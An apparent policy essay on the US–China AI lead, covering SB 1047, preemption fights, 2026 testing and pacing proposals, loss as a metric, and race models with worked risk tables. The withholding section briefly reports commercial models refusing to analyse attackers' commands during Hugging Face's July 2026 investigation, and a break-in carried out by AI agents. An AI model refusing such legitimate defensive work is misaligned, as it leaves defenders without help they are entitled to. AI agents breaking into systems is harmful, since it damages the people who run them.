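Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, quoted both men and disagreed with them. They wrote that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind, so the United States had room to regulate. Their figure came from conversations with Chinese AI researchers. They backed it with weaker evidence, such as the pre-recorded demonstrations at the launch of Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot. They also compared the fear of Chinese AI to Cold War fears of bomber and missile gaps.

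Their figure was probably too high, since the first Chinese model to outscore GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index came out 18 months after GPT-4 did. But 18 months is still three times the length of the proposed pause. No leading developer paused, yet the top American score on that index barely rose in the year after GPT-4's release, and no Chinese model passed GPT-4 in that time. That year is the nearest thing to a test of the institute's claim that six months was too short, though an imperfect one, because American companies were training new models throughout.

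### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and build in a way to shut the models down.

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, set up a website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models. It cited only a New York Times article from the week before, headlined "China Is Closing the A.I. Gap With the United States", and did not say in the letter how large the gap was.

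Measured in time, the gap had not been closing when the firm sent its letter on 2 August 2024. Epoch AI's series puts the Chinese lag at 14 months that May, the longest in the series. The statement was much more accurate as a forecast, because DeepSeek-R1 was only one to four months behind when it came out the following January.

The China argument took up little of the letter. The firm's main objections were to the cost for start-ups, criminal penalties for false safety certificates, new civil liability, vague wording and the required "kill switch". It also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened trade between states. The firm mentioned China again as one of the places developers might move to.

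OpenAI (2024) wanted to protect America's "current global technological lead", again without giving a figure, but it mainly argued that the federal government should handle matters of national security. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", as quoted in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed the bill without mentioning China. She argued in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that reliable tests for dangerous abilities did not yet exist, and that companies would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what others did with them.

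Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it selected models by size and cost, so it could miss small but dangerous ones while burdening large ones in harmless uses. He did not mention China or a gap, and his stated objections would apply whatever the size of any US lead. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all warned about competitiveness (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and a veto message need not give every reason, so those warnings may still have influenced him.

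### The attempts to override state laws

DeepSeek-R1 gave opponents of state regulation a concrete example of foreign competition. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, saying they risked "undermining America's leadership position" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, 2025). In an essay on the roles of Congress and the states, Andreessen Horowitz argued that differing state laws would slow American developers and drive their users to foreign products. It called this risk "our current reality" and cited DeepSeek. DeepSeek's release showed that a Chinese company could compete, but it was poor evidence that state laws were holding American developers back, since Newsom had vetoed the most ambitious state bill four months earlier.

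The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in the summer of 2025. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* then urged Congress and the president to act anyway, arguing that state rules would otherwise put the country behind China. Other supporters of a federal override made the same argument.

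- Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*, told Congress that a patchwork of state rules would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" at the start of a race.
- Josh Vlasto, who co-founded a political fund that backs the AI industry, said state laws would "slow us in the race against China", according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*.

Neither statement says how far ahead the United States was or how much time the laws would cost.

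In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Insurance Journal (2025) attributes it to months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, which had warned of harm to American competitiveness with China. David Sacks, the White House adviser who championed the order, also said that fifty sets of rules would be hard on small companies, and had earlier complained that the states were encouraging "woke AI", according to MeriTalk.

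The question then went back to Congress. Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* reports that the Great American AI Act, a 2026 bill, would override state laws for three years. It also recalls that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". Anthropic has warned about Chinese competition as strongly as anyone, so a company can believe that China is close behind without opposing state rules.

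### The testing order of 2026

In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order under which government agencies would test powerful new models 90 days before release. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, and told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a slightly weaker version, a voluntary testing programme with a period of 30 days instead of 90 (Sheehan, 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*).

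Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said on 13 May that the United States could use its lead to set up a global governance body that included China, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Lehane treated the lead as bargaining power for safety, whereas Trump treated it as something that safety testing might waste, and neither man gave a figure for its size.

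Six days after the signing, Sacks, who had by then left the White House, warned against going further and creating an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, and "every month counts". He named no source, but the figure was reasonable. The month before, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind, and Epoch AI's long-run average was seven months. He did not estimate how many months an approval agency would delay American developers.

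### Kimi K3 and the arguments over slowing down

Kimi K3 came out five weeks later. Axios said the government faced a dilemma, because tougher safety rules could slow American companies just as China sped up, while looser rules could allow the release of dangerous abilities. As evidence that the American lead might have collapsed, Axios compared Kimi K3's rankings with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4, although the two came from different tests of different models.

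Chow lists three questions that officials in Washington faced: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to spread American AI abroad. Safety rules were not the main subject of the immediate debate. Ryan Fedasiuk, the analyst who had written that China had caught up, was less certain when he spoke to Chow. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," he said.

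In the same month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), gives no lead figure, but it describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which makes competition a reason to coordinate. Shengjia Zhao, one of the signatories, added that slowing down would work only if done internationally. According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Anthropic endorsed the statement and Amodei signed it.

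The debate resumed in September. In their report on it, Chan and Castillo gave no lag in months, but noted that Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis index since July, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. Anyone still citing the July rankings was relying on figures that had gone out of date within two months.

That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed the pause on 30 November and wrote that it had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The effect is hard to see in public scores, since OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index by 17 November, though it might have been ahead without the pause.

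### The pacing proposals of November and December

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on common limits to the ability of their models. No company would cross a limit until its methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Altman and Brockman backed the idea in their essay, with safeguards required before each increase in ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

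Pachocki's yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text before the later stages of training. Companies usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

loss = ln(perplexity)

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

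Loss could in principle give a new kind of lead figure. If every developer measured it on the same text, an outsider could calculate a backward-looking gap from published loss curves. Pachocki recognised that publishing the numbers would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

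Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but raised several difficulties. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the two curves cannot be compared to see which company is ahead.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for good results. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's data, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI released them nearly seven months apart, so a lead measured by loss would have shown almost no progress in that time. Kaplan warned that capping loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, possibly "a more dangerous path". He also raised the idea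 of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, whereas OpenAI's essays named no outside verifier.

These objections to the metric would apply whatever the gap with China. By 7 December, the exchange had produced two published loss curves but no agreed limit. In an interview published that day by MIT Technology Review, Pachocki was still calling for a "stopping point".

### Opposite uses of one lead

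The table sets some of these statements beside earlier ones about chip exports.

| Date | Speaker | American lead | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | 2 to 3 years | For regulating AI |
| June 2025 | David Sacks | 3 to 6 months | Against strict chip controls |
| May 2026 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI | A lead, no figure | For a global governance body |
| May 2026 | Donald Trump | A lead, no figure | Against the 90-day testing order |
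| June 2026 | David Sacks | 6 to 9 months | Against an approval agency |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Shrinking quickly | For tighter chip controls |

Sacks and Anthropic both cited a small lead but reached opposite conclusions about chips. Sacks also cited a small lead in arguing against two different policies. His estimate of the lead rose between the two statements, but the measured lag rose too, so there is no reason to suspect that he adjusted the number to suit each argument.

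People have also cited a long lead as a success for chip controls. Chow links the first controls, of October 2022, to an American lead that some experts then put at three years or more. The controls cannot have produced a lead of that size by then, because they were only weeks old when ChatGPT appeared. Toner, Xiao and Ding had better evidence that chips mattered. Among the Chinese language models they studied, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones. This showed that Chinese developers depended on American hardware, but not how many months of their lag that dependence explained.

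### Chinese statements about the gap

Chinese state media have presented the gap as small and shrinking. In October 2026 China Daily led with Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3 per cent. It also quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. Zhang gave no calculation. His estimate was shorter than the three to six months that DeepSeek's researchers were using internally that month, and well below the roughly six-month lag on Epoch AI's index in September.

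The same article acknowledged weaknesses. Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a government research academy, said Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in difficult reasoning and tool use, and that China lagged in original innovation. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said China still had to catch up in advanced chips. Such statements fit the leadership's call for technological self-reliance, which rests on the belief that China is making progress but still depends on foreign technology.

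Chinese officials also describe American AI as a danger. Chan and Castillo report that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system, and named Claude and GPT as tools that make software flaws easier to find and exploit.

### China's own rules

Schmidt said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". By Sheehan's account, the Communist Party began to regulate AI seriously that same year, starting with recommendation algorithms and then deepfakes. It has since issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations, while the American testing order of June 2026 is voluntary.

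The Chinese rule with the greatest effect, from 2023, covers generative AI for the public. Developers must register their models and test them before release with thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, at least 90 per cent of which the model must answer "correctly". They must screen their training data in a similar way. One Chinese executive joked to Xiao that a model could not count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

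The rule slowed companies down at first. Some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. China's lag on Epoch AI's index peaked at 14 months within a year of the rule taking effect, then fell to between four and eight months while the rule stayed in force. Sheehan attributes the recovery largely to talent, capital and engineering, not to regulation, and nobody can say how close China would have come without the rule. But the record contradicts the claim that Chinese developers face no regulatory delays.

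The Chinese AI rules that Sheehan describes are weaker evidence about a mutual slowdown, because none of them limits how capable a model may be, as Pachocki's proposal would. Beijing wrote the first rules to protect censorship, and later added others on labelling AI-generated content, psychological harm and job losses.

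## Whether a short lead is a reason against safety measures

People who cite a short lead against a safety measure rarely spell out the argument. It needs four premises:

1. The lead is short.
2. The measure costs time.
3. The rival will not slow down too.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the risk that the measure reduces.

If all four hold, and the safety measure would delay the leader enough to endanger the lead, the leader should do without it. Most versions of the argument leave out the condition about delay, although it is the easiest part to check.

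The most persuasive version adds that the rival would use AI for worse ends and take fewer precautions. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules that govern it, and that Chinese models were "not far behind" despite a large American advantage in computing power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building the technology would deny people its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers. Suppose a careful leader falls behind a careless rival. The rival's model is then the most dangerous one in existence, so the leader has lost its influence and the world is no safer. (Amodei nevertheless concluded that companies should slow down, so it is possible to fear a Chinese lead and still reject the argument.)

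### What a delay does to a lead

A simple formula shows how a delay reduces a lead:

lead left after a delay = L − d × r × (1 − s)

L is the lead in months and d is the delay. The rival's speed relative to the leader's normal speed is r, and s is the share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader and stops when the leader stops. (In the earlier example of Alder and Birch, r stood for the rate of copying.)

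As an illustration, suppose the estimated lead is six months with a standard error of three, the leader delays for three months, and the rival moves at the leader's speed, so r is 1. If none of the rival's progress depends on the leader, the expected lead after the delay is three months. That is one standard error above zero, so there is about a 16 per cent chance that the lead is gone. If half of the rival's progress depends on the leader, the chance is 7 per cent. If the estimated lead is four months and the rival is independent, the chance is about 37 per cent.

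| Delay | 6-month lead, s = 0 | 6-month lead, s = 0.5 | 4-month lead, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| 15 days | 3% | 3% | 12% |
| 30 days | 5% | 3% | 16% |
| 3 months | 16% | 7% | 37% |
| 6 months | 50% | 16% | 75% |

The top row is the chance that the estimate was wrong and there was no lead. A three-month delay therefore adds about a tenth of a percentage point of risk when the estimated lead is 12 months, about 14 points when it is six months, and 28 points when it is four. The increase is largest, at 38 points, when the estimated lead is a month and a half. For shorter leads the delay adds less risk, because a country that is probably already level has less to lose.

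The chance that a delay would erase a lead depends on the error in the estimated lead as well as its size. If the standard error were one month instead of three, a three-month delay would erase an estimated six-month lead in only about one case in 700. The noise in Epoch AI's scores gives an error of roughly one month for Kimi K3, but estimates from different tests disagree by much more, so three months is the fairer assumption.

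The value of s is even less certain. The private estimate by DeepSeek's researchers implies that Chinese developers without distillation would progress at about 60 to 80 per cent of the American pace, which puts s between 0.2 and 0.4. With a six-month lead and a three-month delay, the chance of losing the lead is then 8 to 12 per cent. But s would be low at the start of a pause and rise only as the rival ran out of existing models to copy. *America First*, an essay published after the release of Kimi K3, argues that American companies could slow down together and keep their lead because open models elsewhere would probably slow down too, though it calls this speculation.

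The formula also depends only on whether a country is ahead, not on how far ahead it is. If every month of lead has some value, the leader loses something by delaying even if it stays ahead.

### How long safety measures take

Most of the safety measures with known durations belong in the upper rows of the table. They range from a day for Anthropic's alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview to about a month for the European code's outside evaluations and the American testing order. The 90-day version of that order and the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have belonged in the lower rows.

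These periods overstate the loss, because the developer can train its next model while testers examine the last one. A 30-day test before release may therefore set the developer back by much less than 30 days.

Other measures slow developers slightly but continuously, rather than delaying them once. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that third-party audits and location checks for chips would add "maybe another 1%" to the burden of current bills. If that means 1 per cent slower progress, developers would lose less than four days a year. A measure that slowed American developers by 10 per cent would set them back more than a month a year, and an independent rival moving at the Americans' normal speed would close a six-month lead in five years. Someone who objects to a permanent rule on these grounds needs an estimate of the yearly loss, which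 none of the political statements against state laws or an approval agency included.

Some safety measures do not shorten a lead. Better protection of a model's parameters against theft, for example, makes misuse less likely and also protects the lead.

### Spending a lead

A lead can also be an argument for caution, since the leader can use the extra time for safety and still be first. On this view, a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it that way. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks, but expresses uncertainty about whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks.

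How much a few months could improve safety depends on how fast safety research advances. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Safety research continues during a pause, and each month of research reduces the danger of all later models by about 8 per cent. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the rate of safety research so that a 12-month pause lowers the risk to 40 per cent, as in that example. The other rows below follow from the same equations.

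| Pause at the start of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 3 months | 66% |
| 6 months | 57% |
| 12 months | 40% |

Even on these assumptions, a leader that paused for its full six-month lead would remove less than a quarter of the risk. If safety research achieved nothing during the pause, the danger would increase slightly, because people would live with the existing models for longer.

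Others think months would achieve less than this. Barnett and Scher write that it could take decades of research to become confident enough to resume development safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply to a second essay by Amodei, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". If so, no national lead that anyone has measured is long enough to make the risk that small.

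This is a good objection to a plan that relies on the lead to solve the whole problem. It is weak against measures with narrower aims, such as a two-week test for dangerous abilities or a month in which companies repair software flaws that a new model can find, because a few weeks may be enough to achieve those aims.

### Whom withholding delays

A developer that keeps a model's parameters private also buys time, but not the same amount against everybody. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, with the many defenders who maintain software and networks. Each group looks for a substitute, for example by stealing the parameters, distilling a hosted model or using a foreign release. The chance that a member of a group has found one after t years is

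1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which that group finds substitutes, so the average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The last column gives what an immediate release would add to each group's expected ability after one year, if the model were equally useful to all of them.

| Group | Average wait | Has a substitute within a year | Added by immediate release |
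|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | very long | almost none | almost 100% |

Withholding the model therefore delays defenders four and a half months longer than it delays the adversaries it is aimed at. Something similar happened in July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by AI agents. It first tried commercial models, which refused to analyse the attackers' commands, so it used its own copy of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

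This does not make release the better choice. Opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get such a model, so release helps them most. Adversaries could also gain more than defenders. If λ were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release would add nearly four times as much to the adversaries' ability as to the defenders'.

Commey also considers giving the model to selected defenders first. They gain a head start only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In the baseline case, where deployment takes about five months on average, the chance of this is 42 per cent if defenders get the model three months before the public and 70 per cent if they get it a year before. Never releasing the model publicly would raise the chance only to 72 per cent. Anthropic tried this policy with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI released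 a model of about the same general ability 16 days later. If that model was an adequate substitute for attackers, a defender working at Commey's assumed speed had only about a 10 per cent chance of being ready in time. However, OpenAI's safeguards may have made its model a poor substitute.

Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, release to defenders first in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and open release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities. When Commey widened or narrowed the ranges of the assumptions, the share for permanent control moved between 8 and 32 per cent. More generally, a lag between two countries' best models does not show how long a particular attacker or defender has to wait.

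### What racers do when they know the gap

Formal models of races help assess the premise that the rival will not slow down, because they derive each side's caution from its situation instead of assuming it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early example, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

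A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. When every team knows every other team's capability,

winner's safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

In equilibrium, the leader uses its whole lead for safety. If that lead is short, the leader takes few precautions, because a little more care would let the second team win by taking risks.

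Armstrong and colleagues then changed what the teams know. For small values of μ, the chance of disaster is

- 1 − μ/(en) if no team knows any capability, including its own;
- 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if each team knows only its own;
- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if every team knows them all.

The table gives results for two teams, including cases with larger μ, where the formulas differ.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
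|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams have no information about progress. Knowing the rival's progress can raise the danger further, because teams that discover they are close cut corners to win. But it can lower the danger, as in the third row, where enmity is moderate and skill matters less.

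Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the model more realistic by adding luck. In their version, with two states, the better score does not always win:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × difference in score))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state ahead by 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 65 per cent at m = 6. They prove that greater decisiveness always raises the risk when states know at most their own capability, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in decisive races. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, it becomes more dangerous at m = 6.

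Published lead figures could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. A publicly known gap discourages the weaker side from taking risks if a few weeks' advantage in AI decides little. But if that advantage decides everything, both sides have reason to hurry when they learn that the gap is small. An exaggerated report that China has caught up would have the same effect as a real change if people believed it.

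Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race as an example. They argue that the United States built missiles quickly because it thought it was far behind, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this. But the United States kept building missiles after it had corrected its estimates, so disclosure might have changed less than they suggest.

Both models assume that safety always reduces performance and that each side chooses its level of safety only once, so neither can respond to seeing the other slow down. They also fix capabilities in advance, so they leave out one side copying the other.

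### Whether the rival will slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. If the better model goes above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Let α be how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, and h the danger of racing. There are three cases:

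- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If h lies between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and a safe pace are stable.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer stable but a safe pace is.

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with h at 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead. If the leader slows down and the follower keeps racing for ever, the leader earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced. If the follower slows down once it has caught up, both stay safe from then on. In this middle range, the prediction that a rival will not slow down is partly self-fulfilling, since each firm races because it expects the other to.

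Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. When a firm keeps its models hidden for some time before deployment, it can break an understanding with a rival and build a lead before the rival notices. In the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay before deployment is short enough, provided the danger never grows too large. Disclosing internal models would make restraint easier to maintain and leads easier to measure.

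Greater danger does not always make firms more cautious. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a race in which the risk continues even after the firms stop. In that case, their restraint depends on how fast the risk grows with further progress. A severe but constant risk cannot stop the race, because firms that may lose everything even if they stop have little to gain by stopping. If firms also doubt that their rivals are rational, they may race to disaster in every equilibrium.

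*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that believing one is behind affects decisions about safety. In the experiment, people's position in the race and their rivals' earlier choices significantly predicted whether they chose unsafe development, while their measured appetite for risk did not. An experimental game is very different from a national AI programme, but the result is a reason to be careful with claims that a country is losing its lead.

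It is uncertain whether the premise holds for China. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard holds back from a risky technology until it catches up if the two states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. China is a capable laggard, so the answer depends on how hostile it and the leader are to each other, which is a matter of judgement. The Chinese government has already imposed rules that delayed its own companies, though their purpose was not to limit dangerous abilities.

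### A short lead as a reason to agree

If the lead is too short to use for safety work, an agreement may be the only way to gain much time. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an agreement could attract both sides because both would gain from it. With an enmity of 0.5 between two teams and a lead of 0.1, the winner's safety in a race with public information is 0.2, so the expected payoff is 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower. If both took full precautions, the same team would win, but the payoffs would be 1 and 0.5. With a lead of 0.4, racing already gives 0.8 and 0.4, so an agreement adds much less. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it adds nothing because the leader takes full precautions anyway.

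A common rule also matters between companies. In Gan's model, three racing companies pass through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The pace that would be best for them jointly takes 69 months and lowers that chance to about 4 per cent. If one company slows down alone, the others slow down only partly. Gan criticises the accord that six AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September 2026 because voluntary safety controls help little if they don't limit speed. A rule that binds every American company removes their fear of losing to each other, but not their fear of losing to China.

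Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a related proposal built around a joint regulatory regime with China.

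The opposite view is that a long lead makes agreement more likely. Noahpinion argues that the Chinese Communist Party, given its desire for power, would be more willing to cooperate on safety if American AI were comfortably ahead. A short lead increases what both sides gain from an agreement, while a long one may improve the leader's bargaining position. But a leader that is comfortably ahead has less need to offer anything, and a follower that expects to catch up soon may prefer to wait. No evidence yet shows whether a short or a long lead makes agreement more likely. IFP, a think tank that studies innovation policy, supports preparing now to be able to slow automated AI research, but warns that "pacing" is a vague term and that a decision to slow down should not be taken lightly. Such preparation reduces the lead only slightly and would be useful whichever view is right.

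### What losing the lead would cost

The last premise compares two harms, and the size of the lead measures neither. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. A small advantage in the best model does not by itself bring military dominance, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. If China's best model matched America's, the United States could still run far more copies of its own. Parrack considers the failure of export controls one of the main ways this argument could prove wrong.

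Whoever judges the two harms can combine them with the chances worked out above. A delay is worthwhile if

fall in chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe > rise in chance of losing the lead × cost of losing the lead

A three-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 9 percentage points on Gan's figures, and raises the chance of losing the lead by about 14 points on the illustrative figures for a six-month lead and an independent rival. On these figures, the pause is worthwhile if losing the lead is less than two-thirds as bad as a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the pause lowers it by only 5 points, and is worthwhile only if losing the lead is less than about 37 per cent as bad as a catastrophe.

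If half of the rival's progress depends on the leader, the pause raises the chance of losing the lead by only 4.4 percentage points. With Gan's higher risk, the pause is then worthwhile even if losing the lead is twice as bad as a catastrophe. All of these results somewhat overstate the case for the pause, because they assume that no rival reaches the dangerous level while the leader waits.
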